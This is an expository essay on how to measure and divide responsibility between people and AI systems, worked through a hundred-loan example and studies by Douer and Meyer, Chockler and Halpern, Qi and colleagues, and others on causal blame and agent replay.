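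Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) address uncertain payoffs in a follow-up paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They check their results against every proper scoring rule, meaning every payoff rule under which reporting honest probabilities earns the best expected score. This helps when researchers are unsure how to score predictions, but it doesn't settle whose interests should count.

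The rational decision-maker also knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of situation. Real officers have to learn this, and the bank has to estimate it. If every application is different, treating the recorded data as complete gives the rational decision-maker the answer to each one, which is close to the hindsight that Guo and colleagues object to. Their main results use this generous estimate as an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases and report that their conclusions held. The 2025 framework instead trains a predictive algorithm on the information people had and recommends testing it on data it hasn't seen.

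That framework also isn't limited to two predictions. It measures how much a rational decision-maker's score could improve by adding some piece of information to what a person's or an AI's decisions already contain. For the hundred loans, suppose we know only the two predictions, and the direction of a disagreement doesn't affect who is likely to be right. Adding the model's advice to the officer's first judgments then raises the best score from 70 to 80, but adding the officer's first judgments to the model's advice doesn't raise it, because the model is more likely to be right on every disagreement. The officer can contribute only by noticing something about particular applications. In a crowdsourced experiment, Guo and colleagues found that an AI improved people's decisions more when it had more information that their own decisions lacked. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*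 (2026) similarly separates how much a signal would help people if they used it optimally from how much it actually helps them, since they may misread the AI or give it the wrong weight.

The two-prediction version fits yes-or-no decisions best. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items. People who received one form of assistance on these items adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9 per cent of the time, so telling them which suggestions to ignore would not have given them the answers.

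### Whether the officer could have known

In discussing the officer's eight lost points, we have assumed that the files contain enough information to settle the disagreements. If instead the screen shows only "approve" or "refuse", and nothing in the file distinguishes the model's good recommendations from its bad ones, the best policy is to follow the model on every disagreement, because it is right on two thirds of them.

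| | Files settle every disagreement | Files settle none |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 90 | 80 |
| Ideal number of switches, out of 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Best expected score with 22 switches | 88 | 77.3 |
| Officer's 22 switches are | Too many | Too few |

The same behaviour counts as over-reliance in one column and under-reliance in the other. In the second column the losses are undefined, because the benchmark equals the baseline and so the formula divides by zero. The officer's actual score of 80 is above the 77.3 that blind choice would give on average, so the truth may well lie between the two columns.

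A bank that disciplines the officer for following the model's wrong advice implicitly assumes that the first column is correct. If the second is closer to the truth, most of the blame belongs with whoever chose a screen that gave her no basis for judging the advice, or assigned her to catch mistakes she couldn't detect. She may still have to answer for the loans because of her role, but "I had no way to tell" would be an honest explanation.

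Before blaming anyone, the bank could give the same files and recommendations to several experienced officers, or train a predictive model on what the screen displayed, and see whether either can pick out the bad recommendations more often than chance. If both fail, that wouldn't prove the information was missing, since a better judge might have found it. But if the officers can pick them out when asked to look, the bank has a much stronger case that this officer should have too.

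The bank could also stop asking the officer to judge the advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI decide independently, and that a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. They simulated this by recombining existing judgments from ten data sets. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but opposed it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. The bank would need a second officer for 30 of the hundred loans, and it would have a record of what each officer thought without the model's influence.

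## An information-theoretic share of human responsibility

Most of the measures so far require either the officer's first judgment or the right answer for each applicant, and banks rarely have these. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model computes the human's share of causal responsibility without either. For yes-or-no decisions, it requires only the system's output and the person's final action, so a bank could calculate the share from an ordinary log, even for the 50 applicants it refused.

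The measure is based on how well someone who knew only the model's advice could predict the officer's decisions. The officer's share of responsibility is 0 if the advice predicts every decision and 1 if it doesn't help predict them at all.

### Entropy and the officer's share

Entropy measures how uncertain you are about something before you find it out. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An officer who approves 99 loans in 100 is easy to predict, so the entropy of her decisions is only 0.08 bits, and if she approved all of them it would be 0. For an action X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is:

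H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In the hundred loans, the officer finally approves 50 applicants and refuses 50, so H(X) is 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y, which here is the model's advice. The officer follows 46 of the 50 recommendations to approve and 46 of the 50 to refuse. Whichever advice the model gives, there is a 92 per cent chance that she follows it:

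H(X|Y) = −0.92 log₂ 0.92 − 0.08 log₂ 0.08 ≈ 0.40 bits

responsibility share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = 0.40 / 1 = 0.40

Knowing the advice removes 60 per cent of the uncertainty about the officer's decisions, and the other 40 per cent is her share of responsibility under ResQu. She departed from the advice on only 8 loans, so the share is not a count of the loans she decided. It is much higher than 8 per cent because the first few exceptions raise entropy steeply. Two overrides, one of each kind, would give her a share of 14 per cent, and 20 would give her 72 per cent.

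*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the expanded numerator of the formula as H(X,Y) − H(X), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the advice and the decision together. Douer and Meyer's original paper on the model gives the correct expression, H(X,Y) − H(Y). This is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the advice is known, whereas the misprinted version gives the remaining uncertainty about the advice.

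The misprint makes no difference for the hundred loans, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. But if the model had recommended approving 80 applicants, and the officer had refused 30 of those and accepted all 20 recommendations to refuse, her share would have been 0.76 with the correct formula and 0.49 with the misprinted one. The error doesn't seem to have affected the published results. Recalculating one of the 2019 predictions from the payoffs and error rates gives the published figure, 73 per cent, with the correct formula and 48 per cent with the misprint.

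### Sixty students sorting rectangles

The 2019 paper tests whether people take on the share of responsibility that the model predicts. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the ranges overlapped, so the students could not be sure from length alone. An automated system also classified each item, showing a red square for "defective" or a green one for "intact". The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether the decision was correct.

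Douer and Meyer controlled how good the students and the systems were. They measured ability as detection sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average defective item and the average intact item. A classifier in this task is right about 69 per cent of the time with a sensitivity of 1 and about 87 per cent with 2.3. Half the students saw defective and intact rectangles that were hard to tell apart (sensitivity 1), and the other half saw rectangles that were easier to tell apart (2.3). Every student worked through 100 items with a weak system and 100 with a strong one. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice.

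The predicted share is that of an ideal participant who knows exactly how good both parties are and combines the two sources of information perfectly.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The students' share fell when the system was better and rose when they were better themselves, as the model predicts. Three of the four measured values are fairly close to the predictions. The exception is the second row, where students who were weak classifiers and had a strong system took on almost four times the ideal share.

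These students gave the coloured square too little weight. An ideal participant with poor information would reject a "green" item only if the rectangle were extremely long, and accept a "red" one only if it were extremely short. The students set both thresholds about half as far from the middle as the ideal participant would. In the signal detection model that Douer and Meyer use, the ideal participant would overrule the system on fewer than 2 items in 100. The students' average thresholds would produce about 10 overrides per 100 items, roughly 4 correcting a mistake and 6 introducing one.

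Together, these students and the strong system had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the square, so their larger share of the decisions consisted partly of extra mistakes.

Douer and Meyer's explanation is that the students overestimated their own ability, as people often do in such tasks, particularly when they perform poorly. The thresholds alone can't establish this, because someone who found it dull to copy the system's light might set the same ones. The students did notice which system was better, rating the strong one's ability to classify items at 5.4 out of 7 and the weak one's at 3.9.

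### A system that raises too many alarms

The second experiment used 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two systems, both with a sensitivity of 2.3. One system weighted mistakes the same way the students' payoffs did. The other was strongly biased towards flagging items as defective. It flagged 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also 65 per cent of the intact ones, so a red square was right only about half the time. A green square was right 99 per cent of the time.

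The predicted human share was 12 per cent with the first system and 73 per cent with the second, because a person who can't learn much from the second system's red square has to judge most of the flagged items personally. The students' measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent. As in the first experiment, their share with the first system was higher than predicted.

With the anxious system, the students handled the red squares almost ideally but made mistakes on the green ones. At their average threshold, they would have rejected about one green item in seven, even though nearly all of those items were intact.

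Across the six group averages in the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as strong support for the model's ability to describe behaviour. But a correlation can be nearly perfect even when the predicted values are far from the measured ones. The model is better at ranking these situations than at predicting the share in each. For two of the six groups, it predicted a share of 12 per cent, while the measured shares were 46 and 43 per cent.

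### What the students thought they contributed

After working with each system, the students rated how much they had contributed and how much they had relied on the system, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who were weaker at classifying gave themselves 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one, while the better students gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. In the second experiment, the average was 4.2 with the anxious system and 2.3 with the other. Across the six groups, the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares.

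Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution quite accurately, but they rescaled the ratings before comparing them with the measured shares. The comparison therefore shows that students could tell in which condition they had contributed more, but not that they knew how much they had contributed. The students' ratings also depended mainly on how good the system seemed and less on what they had contributed. Someone working with an impressive but useless system might therefore underestimate their own share.

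The students also rated how much they agreed that "a human remains responsible" when using each system. Agreement averaged 5.9 with the weak system in the first experiment. With the strong system, it averaged 5.0 among the better classifiers and 4.3 among the others. These ratings are higher than the students' ratings of their own contributions, perhaps because some students took the statement to be about role responsibility.

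### Five other loan officers

ResQu gave sensible results for the students, who were all trying to earn points, but it can give strange ones for other behaviour. Suppose five other officers handle the same hundred applications, each deciding in a different way. Assume their disagreements with the model are split evenly between its recommendations to approve and its recommendations to refuse. The table gives the expected result for the officer who decides by tossing a coin.

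| How the officer decides | Decisions matching the advice | Responsibility share | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 92 | 0.40 | 80 |
| Always follows the advice | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Ignores the advice and keeps the first judgment | 70 | 0.88 | 70 |
| Judges every application correctly, without seeing the advice | 80 | 0.72 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin for each application | 50 | 1 | 50 |
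| Always does the opposite of the advice | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The officer who ignores the advice makes all 100 decisions alone, so her share ought to be 1. It is 0.88 because she and the model are both right fairly often about who will repay. Her decisions match the advice in 70 cases, so the advice helps predict what she will do even if she never looks at it.

This overlap arises partly because the officer and the model are right about the same applicants and partly because they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, they would match on only 62 loans, and her share would be 0.96. But two judges who read the same credit file are likely to be misled by the same things in it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes this informational overlap central to its model, and examines people who neglect it by treating the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when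 it rests partly on what they already know. ResQu counts only what is unique to the human, so anything the two share reduces the human's score.

The flawless officer gets an even lower share, 0.72, for the same reason. This conflicts with the claim in Douer and Meyer's original paper that the human share approaches 1 as the person becomes far more capable than the system. They argue in their proof that such a person relies on their own judgment and therefore acts independently of the system's output. This independence holds if the system is useless, but if the system is right 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect judge who doesn't know the system exists will agree with it in 80 per cent of cases.

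The coin-tosser gets the highest share, a score of 1, because the model's advice does not help predict a coin toss. The score correctly shows that the model had no influence on these decisions, but it is not a sign of good oversight.

The contrarian's share is 0 because her decisions are perfectly predictable from the advice. Without her, all 100 decisions would have been the opposite, and 60 more would have been right. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, interpret a share of 0 to mean that the outcomes would have been the same without human involvement. That is true for the officer who always follows the advice but not for the contrarian.

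### Dependence and influence

Douer and Meyer can answer some of these examples because their model assumes that the human-machine system loses no information and has no internal noise. Any uncertainty about the decision that remains once the advice is known must then come from the person. They also distinguish ResQu from Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are associated. They argue that ResQu covers a whole system of interdependent variables and measures the remaining uncertainty, whereas Theil's coefficient measures the reduction in uncertainty.

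For a single recommendation and a single yes-or-no decision, however, the ResQu share is exactly 1 minus Theil's coefficient. That coefficient measures statistical dependence (how well the advice predicts the decision) rather than influence (how much the decision would change if the advice changed). The defence is a reason for crediting the human with whatever the advice fails to predict, but not for crediting the machine with everything the advice does predict, including judgments that the officer reached on her own.

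*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) discusses the same difference in small artificial neural networks that evolved to navigate a simple environment. Some measures of the networks' autonomy use only observed behaviour, so their results depend partly on the environment the network is in. Causal measures require an experimenter to set parts of the network to chosen states and see how the rest responds. The two kinds of measure can give considerably different results for how far a network's internal states determine its behaviour.

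A bank could run a similar experiment on closed applications, so no customer would be affected. It would replace the model's advice with random recommendations and compute the share again. The officer who ignores advice would match it only by chance, so her share would rise from 0.88 to 1. The original officer switched on 22 of the 30 loans where the model disagreed with her. If she switched at the same rate with random advice, she would depart from about 13 recommendations in 100, and her share would be 0.57 instead of 0.40. That estimate is rough because she might notice that the advice was nonsense and stop following it.

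The contrarian would still score 0. Her decisions depend completely on the advice, so the experiment would measure the advice's influence correctly but miss hers. Measuring her influence would require changing the person instead of the advice and seeing how the outcomes differ, which is closer to counterfactual measures such as the one in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

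### From an average to one decision

The ResQu share is an average over many decisions, and it assumes that people behave consistently over time. Suppose the officer made all 8 of her overrides in the first 50 loans and then followed every recommendation. Her share would be about 0.63 for the first half and 0 for the second, but her share across all the loans would still be 0.40. Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating the share at different times when behaviour may be changing.

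An average also can't settle who was responsible for one particular bad loan. The 2023 paper therefore proposes two measures for single events. The first compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own information alone, and one that combines both. The human share is larger when the combined estimate is closer to the person's own:

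share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, own)]

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

In the paper's example, a person ignores a system's alarm because their own observation strongly suggests there is no problem, but the alarm turns out to be correct. The probability of a real problem is 72 per cent based on the alarm alone, 1 per cent based on the person's observation alone, and 8 per cent based on the best combination of the two. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the alarm's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, which gives the person a 79 per cent share of the responsibility.

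The second measure is how reasonable the action was given the combined estimate. It is calculated by dividing e^U for the chosen action by e^U for the best available action, where U is expected payoff. In the example, ignoring the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6 and responding to it had −8.4, so ignoring it scores 1, or fully reasonable. The person was the main source of the information behind a decision that went wrong, but made the right choice given what they knew. Reporting these findings separately seems very useful for an inquiry, because investigators might otherwise treat a bad outcome as proof of a bad decision.

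The 79 per cent describes how an ideal person would have combined the information. Nobody observed what this person was thinking, so someone who ignored the alarm out of laziness would get the same score. The reasonableness score depends on the unit of the payoffs. If an action is €250 worse than the best one, it scores 0.78 when the bank counts in thousands of euros and practically 0 when it counts in single euros. A bank would need to justify its choice of unit before using the result against an employee.

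### Putting a human in the loop

Regulators often require a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in an automated decision. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer point out that an organisation can comply by adding a person who bases nearly every decision on the system's output. Their extreme example is a weapons operator in an isolated room who authorises fire whenever a light goes on, and so contributes nothing to the choice of target.

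In the ResQu model, the person's share of responsibility is the same whether the system waits for their approval or goes ahead unless they stop it, provided they have the same information and enough time to act in both cases. In practice they may not have enough time, and the model leaves this out.

At a dairy in Israel, the best possible human share of responsibility was zero. The control room receives an alert when a milk container is empty, and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated that 99.975 per cent of these alerts were correct. Operators estimated they could tell whether a container was empty 90 per cent of the time. After an alert, a container was about 99.8 per cent likely to be empty even if the operator believed it was still full. Checking an empty container cost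 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full one cost about 5,040. Given these odds and costs, operators should always obey the alert, even though they will occasionally ruin a tank of milk. Managers at the dairy still held the operator fully responsible in one such scenario, but Douer and colleagues questioned only five employees and call the answers anecdotal.

The rectangle experiments suggest that it would be a mistake for a regulator to require a minimum human share. Weak classifiers raised their share from the ideal 12 per cent to 46 per cent by overruling a system that was usually right, and their results got worse. A bank could also raise its officers' share by replacing a good model with one that recommends refusing almost everybody, much as the oversensitive inspection system showed red squares for almost everything. The officers would then make more of the decisions because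 the advice was less useful.

Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only if they can add something to what the system does, such as independent information or better judgment. The bank might therefore let the officer interview applicants or see documents that the model can't read. Her share might stay low if the interviews mostly confirmed the model's advice. An officer who investigates every application and finds nothing to correct gets a share of 0, the same as one who approves the model's recommendations without opening the files.

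## Attributing a particular error by asking what would have happened otherwise

A customer who wants to know why the bank wrongly refused her loan learns little from an officer's share of responsibility across a hundred loans. A more direct approach is to ask whether that one decision would have gone differently without the model, or without the officer. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for that conduct.

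We can apply the test to the hundred loans because we know the officer's first judgment and the model's advice for each one. Without the model, the officer's first judgments would have stood and 22 outcomes would have been different, 16 for the worse and 6 for the better. Without the officer, the bank would have followed every recommendation and 8 outcomes would have been different, 4 for the worse and 4 for the better. The table applies the same test to the 20 errors.

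| What happened | Errors | Without the model | Without the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer gave up a right judgment for wrong advice | 6 | Right | Still wrong |
| The officer rejected right advice | 4 | Still wrong | Right |
| The officer and the model were both wrong from the start | 10 | Still wrong | Still wrong |

Under the but-for test, the model caused 6 errors, the officer caused 4, and nobody caused the other 10. The bank could not tell those ten applicants that nobody caused the errors in their cases.

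### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails whenever either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so the test doesn't count her throw as a cause, even though it broke the bottle.

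Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the person. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Someone who isn't a cause gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. If one supporter had voted the other way, the candidate would still have won 10–1. But if five other supporters had switched first, the vote would have been 6–5, and this supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole.

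In law, the NESS test addresses this problem by defining a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this test with the structural definition of causes he developed with Judea Pearl, which is the basis for the degree of responsibility.

For the 10 loans that both the officer and the model misjudged, the model's share of responsibility depends on what the officer would have done with correct advice. If correct advice alone would have changed her mind about a loan, the wrong advice has a degree of responsibility of 1 for that error. If she would have stuck to her own view anyway, it has 1/2 at most. Giving the officer and the model 1/2 each for all 10 loans assumes that either mistake would have been enough to cause the error without the other, which we don't know.

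The bottle example has the same difficulty. In a simple causal model that leaves out whose rock arrived first, Suzy and Billy each get a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model, Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0, because we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. But this requires imagining that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree of responsibility returns to 1/2. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility should therefore also publish the causal model behind it.

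Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what people believed before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Two loan officers who sign files without reading them are in a similar position if only one of the loans goes bad.

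### No advice or correct advice

So far, "without the model" has meant that the officer received no advice. An applicant might reasonably ask instead what would have happened if the advice had been correct. The officer switched to the right answer on 16 of the 20 loans where she was initially wrong and the model was right. If she had been as willing to switch on the 10 loans that both misjudged, correct advice would have led her to decide about 8 of them correctly.

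We can do the same for the officer's first judgment. When her first judgment was right and the model was wrong, she kept it 4 times in 10, so a correct first judgment would have prevented the error on about 4 of those 10 loans.

| What we imagine to be different | Wrong advice accepted (6) | Right advice rejected (4) | Both wrong (10) | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
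| Correct advice | 6 | 0 | About 8 | About 14 |
| No officer | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct first judgment by the officer | 0 | 4 | About 4 | About 8 |
| Correct final decision by the officer | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The company that sold the model will want to cite the first row, and the officer's lawyer will want to cite the second. Both comparisons are legitimate, since "no advice" measures the effect of having the model at all, while "correct advice" measures only the effect of its mistakes.

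The right contrast for the officer depends partly on her role. If the bank employed her to catch the model's mistakes, "no officer" is too lenient, because she would not be held responsible for any of the 16 she let through. "Correct final decision" is too harsh, because she would be blamed even for errors that no one could have spotted from the files. A fairer contrast would be a competent officer who checked each application properly, but we can't tell from the data what such an officer would have found.

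The estimates of 8 and 4 are also less certain than they look. Loans that both the officer and the model misjudge may be unusually hard, and the officer might have resisted correct advice more often on those loans. Even if 8 is right, nobody can tell which 8 loans they are, so the estimate doesn't settle any particular applicant's case.

### What a better choice would have cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what somebody did only with actions that were open to them. For an action a and an alternative a′, they first calculate how much likelier a made the bad outcome:

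δ = max(0, Pr(bad outcome if a) − Pr(bad outcome if a′))

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(cost of a′ − cost of a, 0)] / N

A person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it determines how much an action's cost excuses not taking it. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't normally blame him.

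Suppose signing one kind of application straight away leads to a bad loan 20 per cent of the time, and ringing the applicant's employer first would cut this to 8 per cent at a cost of €30. With N at €100, an officer who doesn't ring has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.12 × 70/100, or 0.084. With N at €1,000, it is 0.116. The formula doesn't specify N, so the bank would have to decide how far a €30 cost excuses the officer before it could calculate blameworthiness.

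The probabilities used to judge the officer can differ from the officer's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug in good faith, having been too lazy to read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. A bank could do the same with an officer who never opened the model's documentation.

This measure has trouble with groups because it can assign almost no blame to any member for harm they caused together. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019), 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if 10 or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects many of the others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. One fisherman's choice makes little difference to that outcome, so each has a degree of blameworthiness near 0.

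### Dividing blame with the Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first, including how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then divide the result among them using the Shapley value from game theory. To calculate it, we imagine the members joining the group one at a time, note how much each adds, and average each member's additions over every possible order.

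Ignoring costs, correct advice would have avoided about 14 of the 20 errors, a correct first judgment about 8, and both together all 20.

| Order | Added by correct advice | Added by a correct first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 14 | 6 |
| Judgment first | 12 | 8 |
| **Average** | **13** | **7** |

The Shapley value assigns 13 of the errors to the model's advice and 7 to the officer's judgment. The but-for test left 10 errors with nobody, but the Shapley value always assigns the full total. Friedenberg and Halpern require this of a method, and also that renaming the parties changes nothing and that a party never gets less blame when its contribution to every possible group goes up. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all three requirements.

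The requirement to divide everything is also the easiest to dispute. If the credit bureau supplied a false income figure for some of the 10 loans, the calculation still splits those errors between the officer and the model, because it doesn't include the bureau. Friedenberg and Halpern also discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who argued that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members, just as no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour. Courts sometimes decline to divide it too, by holding defendants jointly and severally liable, which lets the injured person recover the full damages from any one of them.

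The results can depend on facts that are hard to establish. Friedenberg and Halpern invent a committee of seven that votes down a useful bill. One member's degree of blameworthiness rises from 0.073 to 0.120 if changing her vote would have cost her 500 units rather than 2,000, while the group's total stays at 0.390.

A measure can also influence what people and systems do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that the Shapley value doesn't always give an agent an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, a related measure, can assign too much blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how agents would choose their strategies if they weighed the responsibility they might incur against their expected rewards.

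### Avoidable, inevitable and flagged errors

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin adapt these ideas to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They avoid the Shapley value because it can result in blaming whoever contributes most to the work. They also want to judge an AI by what it ought to have known, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition already allows that.

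Their overall measure compares the combined system with a reference policy under which a person decides everything:

blameworthiness = γ × max(0, Pr(error with AI and human) − Pr(error with human only))

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much each policy costs to run. A hospital whose AI missed extra cases of pneumonia could therefore lower its score by saving more money. Qi and colleagues don't specify a formula for γ, and neither of their case studies uses one.

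The first case study used essays by eighth-grade students, written as letters to a newspaper about whether computers are good for society. Two people graded each essay from 1 to 6. If their scores were close, the final grade was the sum, and otherwise an expert decided it. Qi and colleagues replaced one of the two people with GPT-4, added its score to the remaining person's and compared the totals with the correct grades. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.478, so they reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478, or 0.522.

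This doesn't follow their own definition. Kappa is not a probability, so 0.522 does not mean that 52 per cent of the essays got a wrong grade or that errors became 52 points more likely. They also name no reference policy. The obvious choice is the original pair of graders, but the correct grades seem to be the ones this pair produced, so the pair would agree with them almost by definition. Every difference then counts as GPT-4's error, including on any essay it graded better. A single figure for the whole system also doesn't show who was responsible for a particular student's grade.

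The second case study does attribute individual errors. It uses 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. An image classifier, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor, and a weaker neural network served as the AI. The weaker network decided alone when its estimated probability of pneumonia was very high or very low, and passed the rest of the X-rays to ResNet-18. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.896 for ResNet-18 alone and 0.831 for the combined system. Qi and colleagues treat the 0.065 drop as an indication of blameworthiness, although it isn't a difference in probabilities either.

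They then sorted the combined system's 158 errors by asking whether the "doctor" alone would have made them too.

| Type of error | Would the human alone have been wrong? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 73 |
| Inevitable, flagged | Yes | Yes | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable, unflagged | Yes | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 83 |

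### Blame for a flag that would have changed nothing

The rule for avoidable errors is sensible. The "doctor" would have read those 73 X-rays correctly, so flagging them would have prevented the errors. Flagging would not have prevented the 83 unflagged but inevitable errors, because the "doctor" would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues concede that blaming the AI for these may seem counterintuitive, but they defend it by citing a standard for responsible AI that says a system should always consider that asking a person might help.

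That is a norm about how AI systems should behave, and the counterfactual analysis does not support it. It may still be a good norm, since a hospital could reasonably require its software to refer doubtful X-rays even if the doctor sometimes gets them wrong. But the attribution of more than half of the errors in the study depends on it. The AI and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors if the norm is applied and 73 if it is not.

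The rule also makes it easy for the designer to avoid blame. If the AI flagged every X-ray, all 83 of these errors would become the doctor's responsibility, and the same patients would still get the wrong diagnosis.

I think it is better to report the two findings separately. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) does this for teams of AI agents by borrowing four questions from the law of negligence: what duty a party had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. For the 83 X-rays, the system breached a duty to ask for help, if there was one, but the breach made no difference to the diagnosis. The AI itself has no duties, so the designer or the hospital would have to explain the breach.

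Applying the framework to the hundred loans shows another gap. The officer alone would have made 30 errors and the team made 20, so the blameworthiness of introducing the model is 0. Of the 20 errors, 6 are avoidable, because the officer alone would have been right. The other 14 are inevitable, and since the officer sees every application, they all count as flagged and are attributed to her. Blaming whoever made the earliest recorded mistake would split the errors the same way.

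The framework attributes the 6 avoidable errors to the model and the designer of the flagging mechanism, because the model should have referred the applications to a human. But the officer did review all 6 applications and judged them correctly, then changed her decisions to follow the model's wrong advice. This could not happen in the X-ray simulation, because the "doctor" was a separate classifier whose judgments were not influenced by the AI's. The framework has no category for a reviewer who follows wrong advice, which is the main concern in studies of over-reliance.

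A real hospital would also struggle to sort its errors this way. ResNet-18, which stands in for the doctor, can classify every image with little computation, so Qi and colleagues know what it would have decided about the unflagged ones. A hospital would need a doctor to read those X-rays without seeing the AI's answer, which would use up the time the AI was supposed to save. The hospital could do this for a random sample to estimate how many errors were avoidable. To judge whether one patient's misdiagnosis was avoidable, it would need a new reading of that X-ray from a doctor who didn't know how the case had turned out.

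### Replaying the decisions of agents

Investigators can rerun software agents, which they can't do with people. Automated methods for finding the failing step in a log mostly rely on a language model to read the transcript. Du and Chen's system instead removes a message and replays what follows. It first discards commands whose effects, like Billy's rock, never reached the outcome. It then grades the rest using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, and reports a command as a cause only if the bad outcome is less likely in a replay without it. If either of two commands would have been enough on its own to cause the outcome, each gets a degree of 1/2.

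In teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, this method's error in attributing responsibility was about a third of that of a language model acting as judge. Du and Chen also built a benchmark of incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. Their method recovered the planted responsibility exactly and assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the judges always blamed someone. These results are encouraging, but Du and Chen designed both the method and the incidents.

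*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles randomness more directly. It resamples one step from the same agent, continues the run, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. Its tests also used synthetic failures with known causes.

Du and Chen need fixed model weights and random seeds to get an exact result from replay, and they must run replays one at a time, because processing several together can change how the computer rounds numbers. If a supplier hosts the model, they can only repeat the replay many times and report a confidence interval. They also assume that the agents influence each other only through recorded messages. A loan officer meets none of these conditions, because nobody can reset her to the moment before she saw the advice, and a chat with a colleague in the corridor leaves no record.

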